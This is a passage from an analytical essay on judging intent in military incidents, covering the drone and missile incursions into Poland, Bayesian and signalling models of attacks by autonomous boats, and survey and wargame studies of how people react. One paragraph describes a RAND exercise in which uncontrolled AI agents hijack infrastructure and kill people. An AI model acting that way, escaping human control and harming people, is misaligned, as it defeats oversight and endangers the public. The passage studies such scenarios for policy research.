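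The depth of the incursion is better evidence. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist quoted in the same story, said that a jammed drone normally lands or returns to where it came from. A drone can also carry on without satellite signals by using gyroscopes and its last known position, but he thought it would get deep into Poland that way only if someone had programmed a mission there. He acknowledged that spoofing, which feeds a drone false position signals, could push it off course.

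Rzeczpospolita reported that investigators found Polish SIM cards in some of the drones. The cards would let a drone use Polish mobile networks, which also suggests planning. They do not prove that the flight was meant to go so far, because a Ukrainian website had reported Polish and Lithuanian cards in Russian equipment two months before the incursion.

Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, makes the best case for a navigation error. Gerbera drones lack the anti-jamming antennas of Russia's better attack drones and often veer far off course. They had previously strayed into Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia, though never in such numbers.

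Russia may also have sent poorly guided decoys close to the border, knowing that many would cross it and not minding if they did. In the terms of the patrol boat case, that would be a foreseen trigger. This possibility fits the evidence about as well as a planned probe does, and it would account for why Russia seemed unprepared to explain the drones. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, avoided choosing between these explanations by calling the incursion reckless whatever Russia had intended.

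Some of the early evidence turned out to be wrong. Pictures of a wrecked house at Wyryki circulated worldwide as damage from a Russian drone, but Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) reports that an allied fighter's missile had hit it. Prosecutors said on 11 September that none of the drones they had found in the Lublin region carried explosives (Polskie Radio, *Polish prosecutors*, 2025). Two months later, a general said that several did (UNITED24 Media, *Absolutely Real Threat*, 2025). Three days after the incursion, Poland scrambled jets again and closed Lublin's airport for about two hours. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the radar may have picked up the weather.

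By then the question of intent had become political. Trump said the incursion "may have been a mistake", and Prime Minister Donald Tusk rejected the idea, according to Brussels Signal (2025). A deputy prime minister said that every word questioning whether the act was deliberate supported Russian disinformation. The government may well have been right, but these statements left it little room to change its position. Ukrainska Pravda's *Most Poles do not believe Russian drone incursions into Polish airspace were…* (2025) describes a poll in which 81.7% of Poles ruled out a mistake and 10.6% believed there had been one.

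Poland's response was nevertheless defensive. It asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty and called a meeting of the UN Security Council, and NATO began a new air defence mission, Eastern Sentry. These measures made sense whether the drones had been sent to test defences or had strayed off course.

After a year with the wreckage and flight paths, Polish military prosecutors had traced the drone launches to three Russian regions and occupied territory. They closed their investigation in October 2026 because they could not identify who had ordered or directed the flights. Rzeczpospolita's sources say the investigators lean towards the view that the flights were a deliberate test of Polish procedures, also meant to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. Outsiders cannot check this because the findings on motive are secret. Bejda (2026), a deputy defence minister, told members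 of parliament that the military's detailed analysis was also classified.

### Strays and missiles in 2026

Stray drones became common in 2026, and many were Ukrainian. On 19 May, a Romanian jet on NATO duty shot one down over Estonia. Defense News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026) reports that Ukraine apologised about two hours later, before anyone had recovered the wreckage, and blamed Russian electronic warfare. Estonia accepted this explanation. Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports that Estonia's foreign minister called such incidents the direct result of Russia's war and promised closer cooperation with Ukraine on air defence.

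Estonia had its own reason to believe Ukraine, since its military had observed heavy jamming and spoofing that day. Ukraine also had no plausible motive for attacking Estonia. In neighbouring Latvia, where a drone had struck an empty oil refinery the week before, people were angry at their own government, which resigned. Russia read the same flights as proof that the Baltic states were letting Ukraine use their airspace, and threatened them with consequences.

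Friendly governments have since become more careful. When a NATO jet shot down a drone over Latvia in August, an official said the country would not rush to conclude where it came from. Baltic officials worry that Russia might stage an attack with captured Ukrainian drones, according to Mint's *NATO Jet Downs Drone as Concerns Grow Over Russia Threat*. Ukraine would then have no attack of its own to apologize for, but might look evasive if it denied responsibility.

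On 20 November 2026, three Russian cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland during a heavy attack on Ukraine. They hurt nobody. Poland had played down a single missile of the same type that landed in an empty field in July, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Shrugs Off Putin ‘Landing A Couple Of Little Missiles’ In Poland* (2026). This time Tusk said the incident did not look like an accident.

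The timing persuaded him, because European troops were rehearsing a deployment to Ukraine at Nowa Dęba and several defence ministers were there or on their way. Antena 3's *ISW* (2026), a Romanian account of an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says one missile fell about 35 kilometres from the exercise. The institute concluded that Russia had meant to test NATO and discourage support for Ukraine. The timing is some evidence of intent, but weaker than it sounds, because the exercise lasted two weeks and Russia was bombarding western Ukraine with one of the largest barrages of the war. If missiles stray often enough, some will do so at a sensitive time by chance.

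Polish experts identified fragments from all three sites as Kh-101 missiles, and prosecutors said that a plant at Dubna, near Moscow, had made them in the last quarter of 2026 (Meduza's *All three ‘flying objects’ that fell in Poland* (2026)). Russia's ambassador denied any involvement (Notes From Poland's *Russia denies its missiles hit Poland* (2026)). The denial was a poor way to avoid blame, because a government can plead a guidance failure, the most innocent explanation, only if it admits that the missile was its own. Trump offered that explanation instead, according to Meduza's *Trump says Putin launched a couple of small missiles into Poland* (2026), which presents his remark that Putin had been landing missiles "by mistake" as a comment on the strikes. Freedom Bunker dates the remark to the day before the strikes, when it could only have referred to earlier incidents.

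Poland did not try to shoot the missiles down, because the situation did not meet the conditions in its rules of engagement. Three nights later a Russian drone entered Poland near the village of Dorohusk. The operational commander authorised a shot but held fire when the drone turned back towards Ukraine, according to YAC News' *Russian drone crossed into Poland deliberately, Zalewski says* (2026). The deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, assumed that Russia had sent it on purpose, but he also warned that expelling the Russian ambassador could strain relations enough to risk war. On 3 December the Kremlin warned Poland against shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine and promised to respond, according to Novinky's *Kreml varoval Polsko před sestřelováním ruských střel nad Ukrajinou* (2026).

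### The Kargu-2 in Libya

None of these disputes depended on whether a machine had chosen the target, but a UN panel of experts raised that question about Libya in March 2021. The panel reported that a year earlier, remotely piloted drones or autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, had hunted down retreating fighters. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to their operator.

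The panel described what the Kargu-2 drone could do but left open which mode it was in, and it did not clearly establish that the drone had killed anyone. Many news outlets nevertheless announced that a robot had killed on its own for the first time. The manufacturer said that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks.

Investigators would not be able to tell from wreckage which mode the drones were in, and the people who launched them had no reason to publish it. A UN panel had about a year to investigate and did not establish it.

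### What moved the judgements

| Incident | Relations beforehand | Response of the side that fired or launched | Deaths | Victim's public reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | Friendly | Prompt apology | 37 | Mistake |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | In combat that day | Regret, while defending the act | 290 | Deliberate |
| Tornado, 2003 | Allies | Admission | 2 | Mistake |
| Global Hawk, 2019 | Hostile | Claimed it as deliberate | 0 | Perhaps a mistake |
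| Poland, September 2025 | Hostile | Denied targeting Poland | 0 | Deliberate |
| Estonia, May 2026 | Friendly | Apology in about two hours | 0 | Mistake |
| Poland, November 2026 | Hostile | Denied the missiles were Russian | 0 | Deliberate |

In every row except the Global Hawk's, the government's reading matches its relations with the attacker before the incident. Trump had a reason to read the Global Hawk attack as a mistake, because that made restraint easier to defend. Judging an attack by prior relations is partly sound, since a hostile state is more likely to attack on purpose. But a hostile state will also have accidents, and its victims will tend to misread them. State A and State B are rivals, so State B will probably lean towards reading the attack as ordered even before it has looked at the track.

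The effect of prompt admission is harder to judge, because the states that apologise promptly are also friendly ones. In 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and Poland and NATO soon concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. Ukraine denied it, but Poland still called it an accident, so friendship was enough without an admission. After the shooting down of Iran Air 655, a quick admission by the United States did not persuade Iran, an enemy, that it was a mistake. However, the United States had admitted only the shooting and insisted that it had acted properly. None of these cases includes a hostile state that promptly admitted fault and showed its records, which is what State A would have to do.

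Evidence did more to establish who had fired than why. Polish investigators could trace a missile to its factory, but Iraq did not make its pilot available to investigators and its account was still believed. The American navy published findings that contradicted its government's first account, and these did not convince Iran. Deaths seem to have affected how strongly governments responded more than how they judged intent. Compensation came years after governments had reached their conclusions, so it could settle a dispute without changing anyone's view of how it began.

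Seven cases cannot support much more than this. They are well known because they were serious or disputed. Incidents that two navies settled quietly with a phone call leave fewer traces, so admitting a mistake may work better than the table suggests. All seven cases involve the United States or its allies. Public statements may also differ from private beliefs, since Washington wanted good relations with Iraq in 1987 and Warsaw wants its allies to take Russia seriously. Intent is still unknown in both Polish cases, so there is no way to count how often victims judged it correctly. The F/A-18 was the only aircraft apparently shot down by a weapon without a human order to fire, and it belonged to the same armed forces as the weapon.

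## Why does delegating force to a machine obscure intent?

In most of those cases, governments judged an attack by what they already thought of the attacker. Theories of signalling explain why they had so little other evidence, and why they would have had even less if a machine had fired.

### Acts as messages

Governments cannot see what a rival intends, so they infer it from what the rival does. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that military planners traditionally study an enemy's capabilities, whereas deterrence, which means dissuading someone from acting by threatening to respond, depends on intentions. He thought the hardest part was communicating one's own intentions. A signal is an act or message by which one state tells another what it intends. Moving a warship or firing across a bow is often a signal, so State B may take the patrol boat's burst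 for one even if nobody in State A meant to send it.

Words alone convey little about a state's intent, because a state that is bluffing can threaten to fight as easily as one that means it. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) gives the standard view that a threat is convincing only if a bluffer would lose too much by making it, which political scientists call a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their own hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking.

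A state can make a false denial as easily as an empty threat. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. The Soviets could have asked Washington over the hotline, but Scharre points out that the Americans would have denied a real launch too, so their answer would have been useless.

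People also tend to see purpose in accidents. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed in 1968 that decision-makers see other states as more hostile, centralised and disciplined than those states are. They know how much bargaining and confusion goes into their own policies, but they see only the results of another country's policymaking and look for a plan behind them. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and the other side's behaviour was official policy. Jervis adds that Soviet leaders seemed to believe nothing was accidental.

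A government may not know that it has sent a message. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both tried to limit which targets they bombed. Neither bombed as accurately as it thought, so neither realised what damage the other was seeing. Similarly, if the patrol boat's radar failed and its log wrongly recorded a fast approach at 300 metres, State A would believe it had fired in self-defence and would take State B's protest as unprovoked hostility.

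### How much the burst tells State B

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far an event should change someone's mind. Here it requires knowing how often State A attacks on purpose and how often its boats attack by accident. The probability that an attack was deliberate is the deliberate rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for any navy.

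Suppose there is a 0.5% chance in any month that State A deliberately attacks one of State B's cutters, and a 0.05% chance that a crewed boat attacks one by accident. If an attack happens, the probability that it was deliberate is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. The table repeats the calculation for autonomous boats with higher accident rates. In the last column, State B overestimates its rival's hostility, as Jervis would expect, and puts the monthly chance of a deliberate attack at 2%.

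| Boat | Accidental attacks per month | Chance that an attack was deliberate | State B's estimate if it exaggerates hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 0.05% | 91% | 98% |
| Autonomous | 0.5% | 50% | 80% |
| Autonomous, less reliable | 2% | 20% | 50% |

State A's leaders attack on purpose equally often in all three rows. State B learns less about them from a burst in the lower rows because accidents cause such bursts more often there.

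State A could end up in the bottom row even if each of its boats is as reliable as a crewed one. If it puts forty in the strait, there is about a 2% chance that at least one will fire by accident in a given month. A crewed fleet of that size would have the same problem, but few navies could afford the sailors. Scharre reports a similar calculation for the Patriot batteries in Iraq. With 60 batteries deployed and coalition aircraft flying 41,000 sorties, the batteries had potentially millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so pilots could die even if the failure rate was tiny.

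State B's best response depends on the stakes as well as the probability that the attack was deliberate. Suppose that retaliating for an accident would do it 20 units of harm, and that letting a deliberate attack pass would do it 30. It should then retaliate if the probability is above 40%, because 40% of 30 equals 60% of 20. This rule still leads to mistakes, since State B will hit a state that intended nothing half the time when it retaliates at 50%, and will leave a deliberate attack unanswered one time in five when it holds back at 20%.

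State B will not know the accident rate. State A has a reason to understate it before an incident, to make its boats look formidable, and to overstate it afterwards.

The calculation also treats every attack as either deliberate or accidental, but an attack under a delegated rule may be neither. Suppose that half of the 2% in the bottom row comes from rules whose authors expected the boat to fire on State B's cutters. Then somebody in State A ordered 20% of the attacks, but in 60% of them somebody had either ordered the attack or loaded a rule they expected to cause it. Two governments that agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether State A meant to attack.

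### "It was a malfunction"

Suppose that an officer of State A ordered the burst, but State A blames the radar. Let G be what State A gains if State B holds back, p the chance that someone exposes the lie, and L what State A loses if that happens. State A benefits from lying, on average, when G is greater than p times L. If G is 10 and L is 40, this is true when p is below 25%. State A holds the only records, so p might be 10%, which makes the expected loss 4, compared with a gain of 10.

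State B knows that State A might plead malfunction even if the attack was deliberate, so it discounts the claim. Suppose that an innocent State A would always plead malfunction and a guilty one would do so 80% of the time. If State B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate, the plea lowers its estimate only to about 44%. An honest government gets little benefit from telling the truth, because a dishonest one would usually say the same thing.

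Shared evidence makes a lie more likely to be exposed. Suppose State A has to hand over the radar recording and the record of the control link, and State B's experts would detect a forgery half the time. The expected loss from lying rises to 20, twice the gain, so a sensible state would not falsely claim a malfunction. The evidence helps even if some guilty states lie anyway. If an innocent state's records pass inspection nine times out of ten and a guilty state's only one time in ten, records that pass lower State B's estimate that State A is guilty from 50% to 10%. This only works if the boats keep usable logs and some inquiry can examine them.

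Evidence does less to deter lying when the stakes are high. If the lie gives State A a week to seize an island, G might be 30, and lying is worthwhile unless the chance of exposure is above 75%. Evidence also does less to deter a government with little reputation left to lose. If State A would lose only 12 from exposure, a lie worth 10 is worthwhile until the chance of exposure reaches 83%. Exposure also has to come soon enough to matter. Polish prosecutors took a year to investigate the drones of September 2025 and then kept their findings on motive secret.

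Unreliable boats make lying more attractive, because a rival who knows that they misfire will more readily believe that an attack was an accident. If this tempted State A to attack on purpose twice as often, the chance that an attack in the table's bottom row was deliberate would rise from 20% to 33%. An honest navy with unreliable boats would then face more suspicion, because a dishonest one could pass off deliberate attacks as misfires.

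A government can also mislead without lying. If the commanders loaded the rule expecting the boat to fire on State B's cutters, the statement "nobody ordered this" is true, and the control-link record would confirm it. State B could not know that anyone had wanted the result without seeing the rule and learning what the commanders expected it to do.

### Giving up the power to stop

Delegation can also make a government's intentions clearer, if it happens openly and before any shooting. Schelling used the old example of an army that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy no longer has to guess whether the army will retreat, because it can't. This gives the army an advantage, because only the enemy can now prevent a clash. Schelling borrowed the legal phrase "last clear chance" to describe this. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if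 the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically".

State A could do something similar by announcing that, from midnight, its boats will fire on anything that crosses a certain line and that nobody ashore will be able to stop them. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) suggests that openly switching weapons to autonomous operation can show determination in this way. In a wargame at RAND, an American research organisation, players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve.

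The threat can work even if the boats do not fire every time. Schelling (1980) described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the person making the threat does not fully control whether it is carried out. For example, if you threaten to capsize a rowing boat and drown both of you, your companion will not believe you, but they may if you start rocking it, because it could tip over whether you want it to or not.

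Schelling worked out how likely the boats must be to fire to deter State B. Suppose State B gains 1 by crossing the line unharmed and loses X if the boats fire. It will stay away if the chance of their firing is greater than 1/(1 + X). If X is 4, a chance slightly above 20% is enough.

He also allowed for threats that go off by mistake, as when a watchdog bites someone who was not trespassing. Suppose the chance that a boat fires on State B when State B has stayed behind the line is a fraction *a* of the chance that it fires on a trespasser. State A gains 1 if State B complies and loses Y if a boat fires by mistake. The threat is worth making only if the chance of firing on a trespasser is below 1/(*a*(1 + Y)). If Y is 9 and *a* is a quarter, the limit is 40%, so any chance between 20% and 40% will work. If the software is worse at recognising trespassers and *a* is 0.6, the limit drops to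 about 17%. That is below the 20% needed to deter State B, so no setting would work.

An autonomous mode is also a poor substitute for a burnt bridge, because an enemy can see that a bridge is gone but cannot see a software setting, which State A could quietly change back. Sacks illustrates the problem with a naval blockade whose weapons attack any ship that comes too close. If the weapons work predictably and the approaching side believes they do, the blockade is a tripwire, which he considers the most stable case. If they are unreliable but the other side believes in them, the defender is bluffing successfully. If they work but the other side doubts it, its ships may come too close and be attacked. If they are unreliable and the other side doubts them, neither side knows what will happen.

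To convince State B, State A would have to reveal something about how the boats work, such as the distance at which they fire, and State B's captains could then stay just outside that range. Schelling noticed the general problem that evidence proving a threat may also help the enemy defeat it. If State A had announced that its boats would fire without human approval, it could also hardly excuse a later burst as an accident that nobody had ordered.

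Sending an empty boat also risks little. Governments have traditionally stationed small numbers of soldiers where an attacker would have to kill them, because the deaths would push their country into the war. Sterbenz and Trager argue that autonomous weapons can replace such forces when a strong state faces a weak one. A state is willing to fight when its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the cost of the war, and autonomous weapons lower that cost enough to make the strong state's threat believable. Rivals who can devastate each other's territory would still suffer heavily in a war, so sending drones proves little, and Sterbenz and Trager expect governments to keep putting people at risk when they want a rival to believe them. RAND likewise concluded from its wargame that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. If State A and State B are roughly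 equal, the patrol boat is weak evidence that State A would go to war over the strait.

### When both sides use machines

Suppose State B replaces its cutter with an uncrewed vessel whose software turns it towards any ship that points a gun at it, to present a smaller target. State A's boat points its gun at anything that comes within 500 metres. When the vessel drifts to 490 metres, State A's boat aims at it. The vessel turns towards the boat and speeds up, the boat warns it and then fires, and the vessel fires back. Each rule is sensible on its own, and the whole exchange might take ten seconds. Both governments could then publish complete and honest records showing that their own vessel had only reacted.

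Scharre compares this danger to a stock-market crash. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the regulators' first report, a program made a huge sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it and drove prices down. Other researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 American prosecutors indicted a London trader for manipulating the market with his own algorithms. Investigators studied the trading data for years and still disagreed about how much of the crash anyone had intended, whereas State B would have to decide much sooner and with less evidence.

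Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015 they tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre notes that war has no referee who can call "time out". The human approval that he calls a fail-safe can act as a circuit breaker by stopping one mistake from setting off the next. But a navy that pauses on its own leaves its boats exposed if the other side keeps firing. Competitors also keep their software secret, so State A and State B cannot test their vessels together beforehand.

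An exchange like this is inadvertent escalation, in which one side makes a conflict more severe without meaning to, or without expecting to. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a state crosses a line that it considers harmless but its opponent considers significant. State B's engineers would have thought of the turn as a defensive manoeuvre. In RAND's wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation.

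Speed would matter less if machines could recognise an attempt to stop. The RAND researchers think machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A captain trying to calm things down might turn his ship away in a wide arc that first brings it closer to State A's boat. A person watching would understand the turn, but the boat would register only a continued approach.

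Delegation also makes restraint harder to show. When a crewed ship is provoked and doesn't fire, its rival can credit the captain with patience. If State A's boat doesn't fire, State B cannot tell whether somebody chose to hold back or the cutter never met the rule's conditions for firing.

### Can autonomy steady a crisis?

Some researchers expect uncrewed weapons to make crises safer. In wargames and surveys described by The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Erik Lin-Greenberg found that the loss of a drone provokes milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Leys proposes that if uncrewed weapons absorb the first strike, governments can have more time to find out who fired and why before they respond. Sterbenz and Trager add that machines do not panic, although both researchers worry about machine speed. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, claims that AI destabilises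 crises have had little testing.

The Forge responds by pointing to moral hazard, the tendency to take greater risks when you don't bear the consequences. On 10 February 2018, an armed Iranian drone flew into Israel from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase that had launched it. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, Israel attacked air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the fighting stopped only after Russia intervened. The Forge argues that Iran was highly unlikely to have risked a crewed aircraft on that flight. In 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on its sensors. The Russian pilot might not have tried this on an aircraft with people aboard.

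These incidents don't contradict Lin-Greenberg's finding, because uncrewed weapons may have both effects, as the Global Hawk case suggested. A few selected incidents cannot show which effect is larger.

The benefits come mostly from having no crew aboard. A remote-controlled boat protects State A's sailors as well as an autonomous one, and its operator can say afterwards what they did. Letting the boat choose when to fire makes those sailors no safer, since they are already ashore, and it endangers the people on State B's cutter. It can also lengthen or shorten the time people have to think, depending on the rule for firing. A boat that must wait until something hits it gives both governments longer, but one that may fire at 500 metres gives State B's captain less.

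Autonomy can also calm a crisis by creating doubt about intent. If State B thinks there is only a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate, it has good reason to hold back, and its leaders can tell an angry public that the boat probably malfunctioned. But an aggressor could exploit the same doubt, and repeated attacks would not prove intent, because a fault in shared software would also cause them. State B would learn more from what State A does next. Withdrawing every boat with that software would be evidence of a malfunction, because it would leave State A's side of the strait unpatrolled, which a government trying to take the strait would be reluctant to do.

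## What do experiments show about how people and AI models read such attacks?

If autonomous boats fire by accident more often than crewed ones, an attack by an autonomous boat is weaker evidence that State A meant it, so State B should be slower to retaliate. Real incidents are too few and too different to test this prediction. Experiments can change one detail and hold the rest constant. In a survey experiment, for example, researchers give people different versions of the same story and compare their answers. Studies so far have tested parts of the prediction, and several suggest that people and AI models do not react to machine-initiated attacks as predicted.

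### Punishing an accident

The most direct evidence comes from *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022), which reports two survey experiments with US national security experts. One compared an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops with an accident that involved only human operators. The experts thought retaliation was more justified after the accident with the AI-enabled weapon. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg take this as a sign that security professionals forgive a machine's error less readily than a similar human error.

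This result does not necessarily contradict the prediction, because both versions of the story described an accident. The experts did not have to infer whether the rival had meant to attack, so the experiment measured how harshly they judged it for an unintended attack. They may have blamed the rival's government for trusting a machine with lethal force. They may also have expected the same software to kill again and seen retaliation as a way to get the weapon withdrawn.

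Either motive changes State B's decision. The earlier threshold of 40% assumed a loss of 20 for retaliating after an accident, a loss of 30 for letting a deliberate attack pass, and no loss for letting an accident pass. Now suppose that State B loses *d* by letting an accident pass, because State A will keep sending boats that misfire. If *p* is the chance that the attack was deliberate, State B should retaliate when 30*p* + *d*(1 − *p*) is greater than 20(1 − *p*). The threshold falls from 40% to 25% if *d* is 10, and to about 14% if *d* is 15.

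With the least reliable boats, State B put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20% and did not retaliate. It would now retaliate at 20% if *d* were above 12.5. Unreliability makes an attack weaker evidence of intent, but it also raises *d*, because an unreliable boat is more likely to hit the next cutter. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment suggests that experts take something like *d* into account, but it cannot show whether *d* is large enough to outweigh doubt about intent, because intent was not in doubt in the experiment.

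This result is compatible with Lin-Greenberg's earlier finding that losing a drone provokes milder retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft, because that research varied what the victim lost and this experiment varied what the attacker used. State B's case combines the worse condition from each study, since an autonomous boat fired on a crewed cutter. People who expect uncrewed weapons to calm crises are usually thinking of cases where the machine is the one attacked.

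In the other experiment, the experts were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed their own side's intelligence than when people had. State B's officials might therefore hesitate longer if software, rather than human analysts, concluded from the radar track that the attack was deliberate. This finding is hard to reconcile with the research on automation bias, but the tasks may explain the difference, since no participants in the automation bias studies had to decide whether their country should use force.

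Both results come from American experts' responses to hypothetical crises. An expert who rates retaliation as more deserved in a survey might still advise against it in a real crisis.

### Games in which players did not know enough

Survey respondents usually answer alone, after reading a short text. Wargames and crisis exercises let people argue, ask questions and deal with the results of their earlier choices, but most have too few players for precise measurement.

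*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, each with 11 to 14 people playing the US president's senior security officials. A huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide.

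During the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to forestall China around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. The players wanted faster ways to trace an attack to its source and a way to tell whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or because somebody intended it.

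The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. State B could similarly keep its cutters more than 500 metres from State A's boats until it knows more. But the players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. The Bayesian calculation deals with doubt about why an attack happened, which favours waiting, but doubt about whether another is coming can favour acting at once. State B would have both kinds of doubt in the first hour.

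The organisers designed the exercise to find out which capabilities officials would wish for, so the players' wish for better attribution is unsurprising. The exercise had no comparison group, and the organisers changed the scenario slightly between runs. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. The exercise shows convincingly that different suspects would require incompatible responses, but it is much weaker evidence of what a real government would do.

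CSIS, an American think tank, ran a more controlled test in 2023. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, led a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that they gave one group an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and told the other that these were unknown. Without telling the players, the organisers had scripted the rival's moves to worsen the crisis in each of three rounds.

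In the opening round, before any shooting, players picked three responses from a menu of 24. Both groups mixed diplomacy with economic and military pressure, and CSIS found no statistically significant difference in their strategies. The group that knew its rival's capabilities chose the mildest kind of signal 10 times, compared with 4 in the other group. The group that did not know them preferred medium-strength moves to test the rival, which made up 60% of its choices, compared with 36% in the group that did. Some players worried that the rival's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, but they expected direct talks between governments to prevent this.

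The rival then struck an airfield and a naval base, killing about 20 of the ally's personnel and four of the players' own military advisers, and in the last round it attacked both countries heavily. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the last round, players who knew the rival's AI capabilities chose limited strikes, while those who did not chose a more aggressive conventional response, arguing that hitting harder would make up for their lack of intelligence.

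CSIS went too far in concluding that its results run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. With 29 players, who also discussed their choices with others in the same room, the study could easily have missed a fairly large effect. No group faced a rival without AI, so the games compared known AI with unknown AI and could not show whether AI itself makes crises worse. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players and variations.

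The difference in the last round matters more for State A and State B. Experienced people used more force when they knew less about their rival's software. This is consistent with the Bayesian prediction, because the rival's strikes were openly deliberate and the players were unsure about its capabilities. But it suggests that keeping the patrol boats' software secret might make State B's response more violent if fighting starts.

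RAND's 2020 wargame, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, seems to conflict with CSIS's, but the two games tested different things. In RAND's game, some decisions happened at machine speed. CSIS's players had time to talk and choose from a menu in every round, and its researchers assumed that no senior leader would hand all decisions in a crisis to an algorithm. That may be right about heads of government, but State A's boat could start a crisis without its leaders handing over those decisions. CSIS's design did not allow for that kind of event. RAND calls its work exploratory, and one game can show how machine speed might cause escalation but not how often it would.

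### Threats that a machine would carry out

RAND's players tried to show resolve by handing control to machines. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether this convinces people on the receiving end. They used the most extreme case, a nuclear weapon that a computer would launch.

Their respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone read that President Putin had vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read that he had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version people would carry out the threat, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. Western intelligence agencies confirmed the order in both versions and, in the second, also confirmed that the system was switched on.

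Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on 800 members of the British public in 2023 and about 1,060 more in 2024. The second public survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the difference. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 British members of parliament, each of whom read both forms of the threat. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that people would carry out.

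| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (0.56 points) |
| Unwillingness to cross the line | Up (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | No significant change | Up (support about 9 points lower) |
| Belief that Russia would use one by mistake | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change (1.61 points) |

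The public found the automated threat more believable, as the theory of tying one's hands suggests. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% for either form of threat, but they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and chose to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs might find it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down from a computer. The results fit both explanations, and Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence on automation somewhat inconsistent.

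Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents thought Russian nuclear use likely after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat. Among MPs, the explicit threat raised the estimated chance by 3.62 points even when people would carry it out, several times the effect of automating it. State A might therefore deter State B's cutters better by stating publicly which line they must not cross than by announcing that nobody can call off its boats.

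The 2023 figures also show a weakness in automated threats. Automation raised the perceived danger of crossing the line by 12.3 points, and that of a nuclear launch when nobody had crossed it by more than 13. In Schelling's account, a threat works because obeying is safer than disobeying. Automation made both look more dangerous by about the same amount, so strictly speaking it gave NATO no extra reason to obey. More respondents opposed defiance anyway, perhaps because the whole situation frightened them and they did not compare the two risks.

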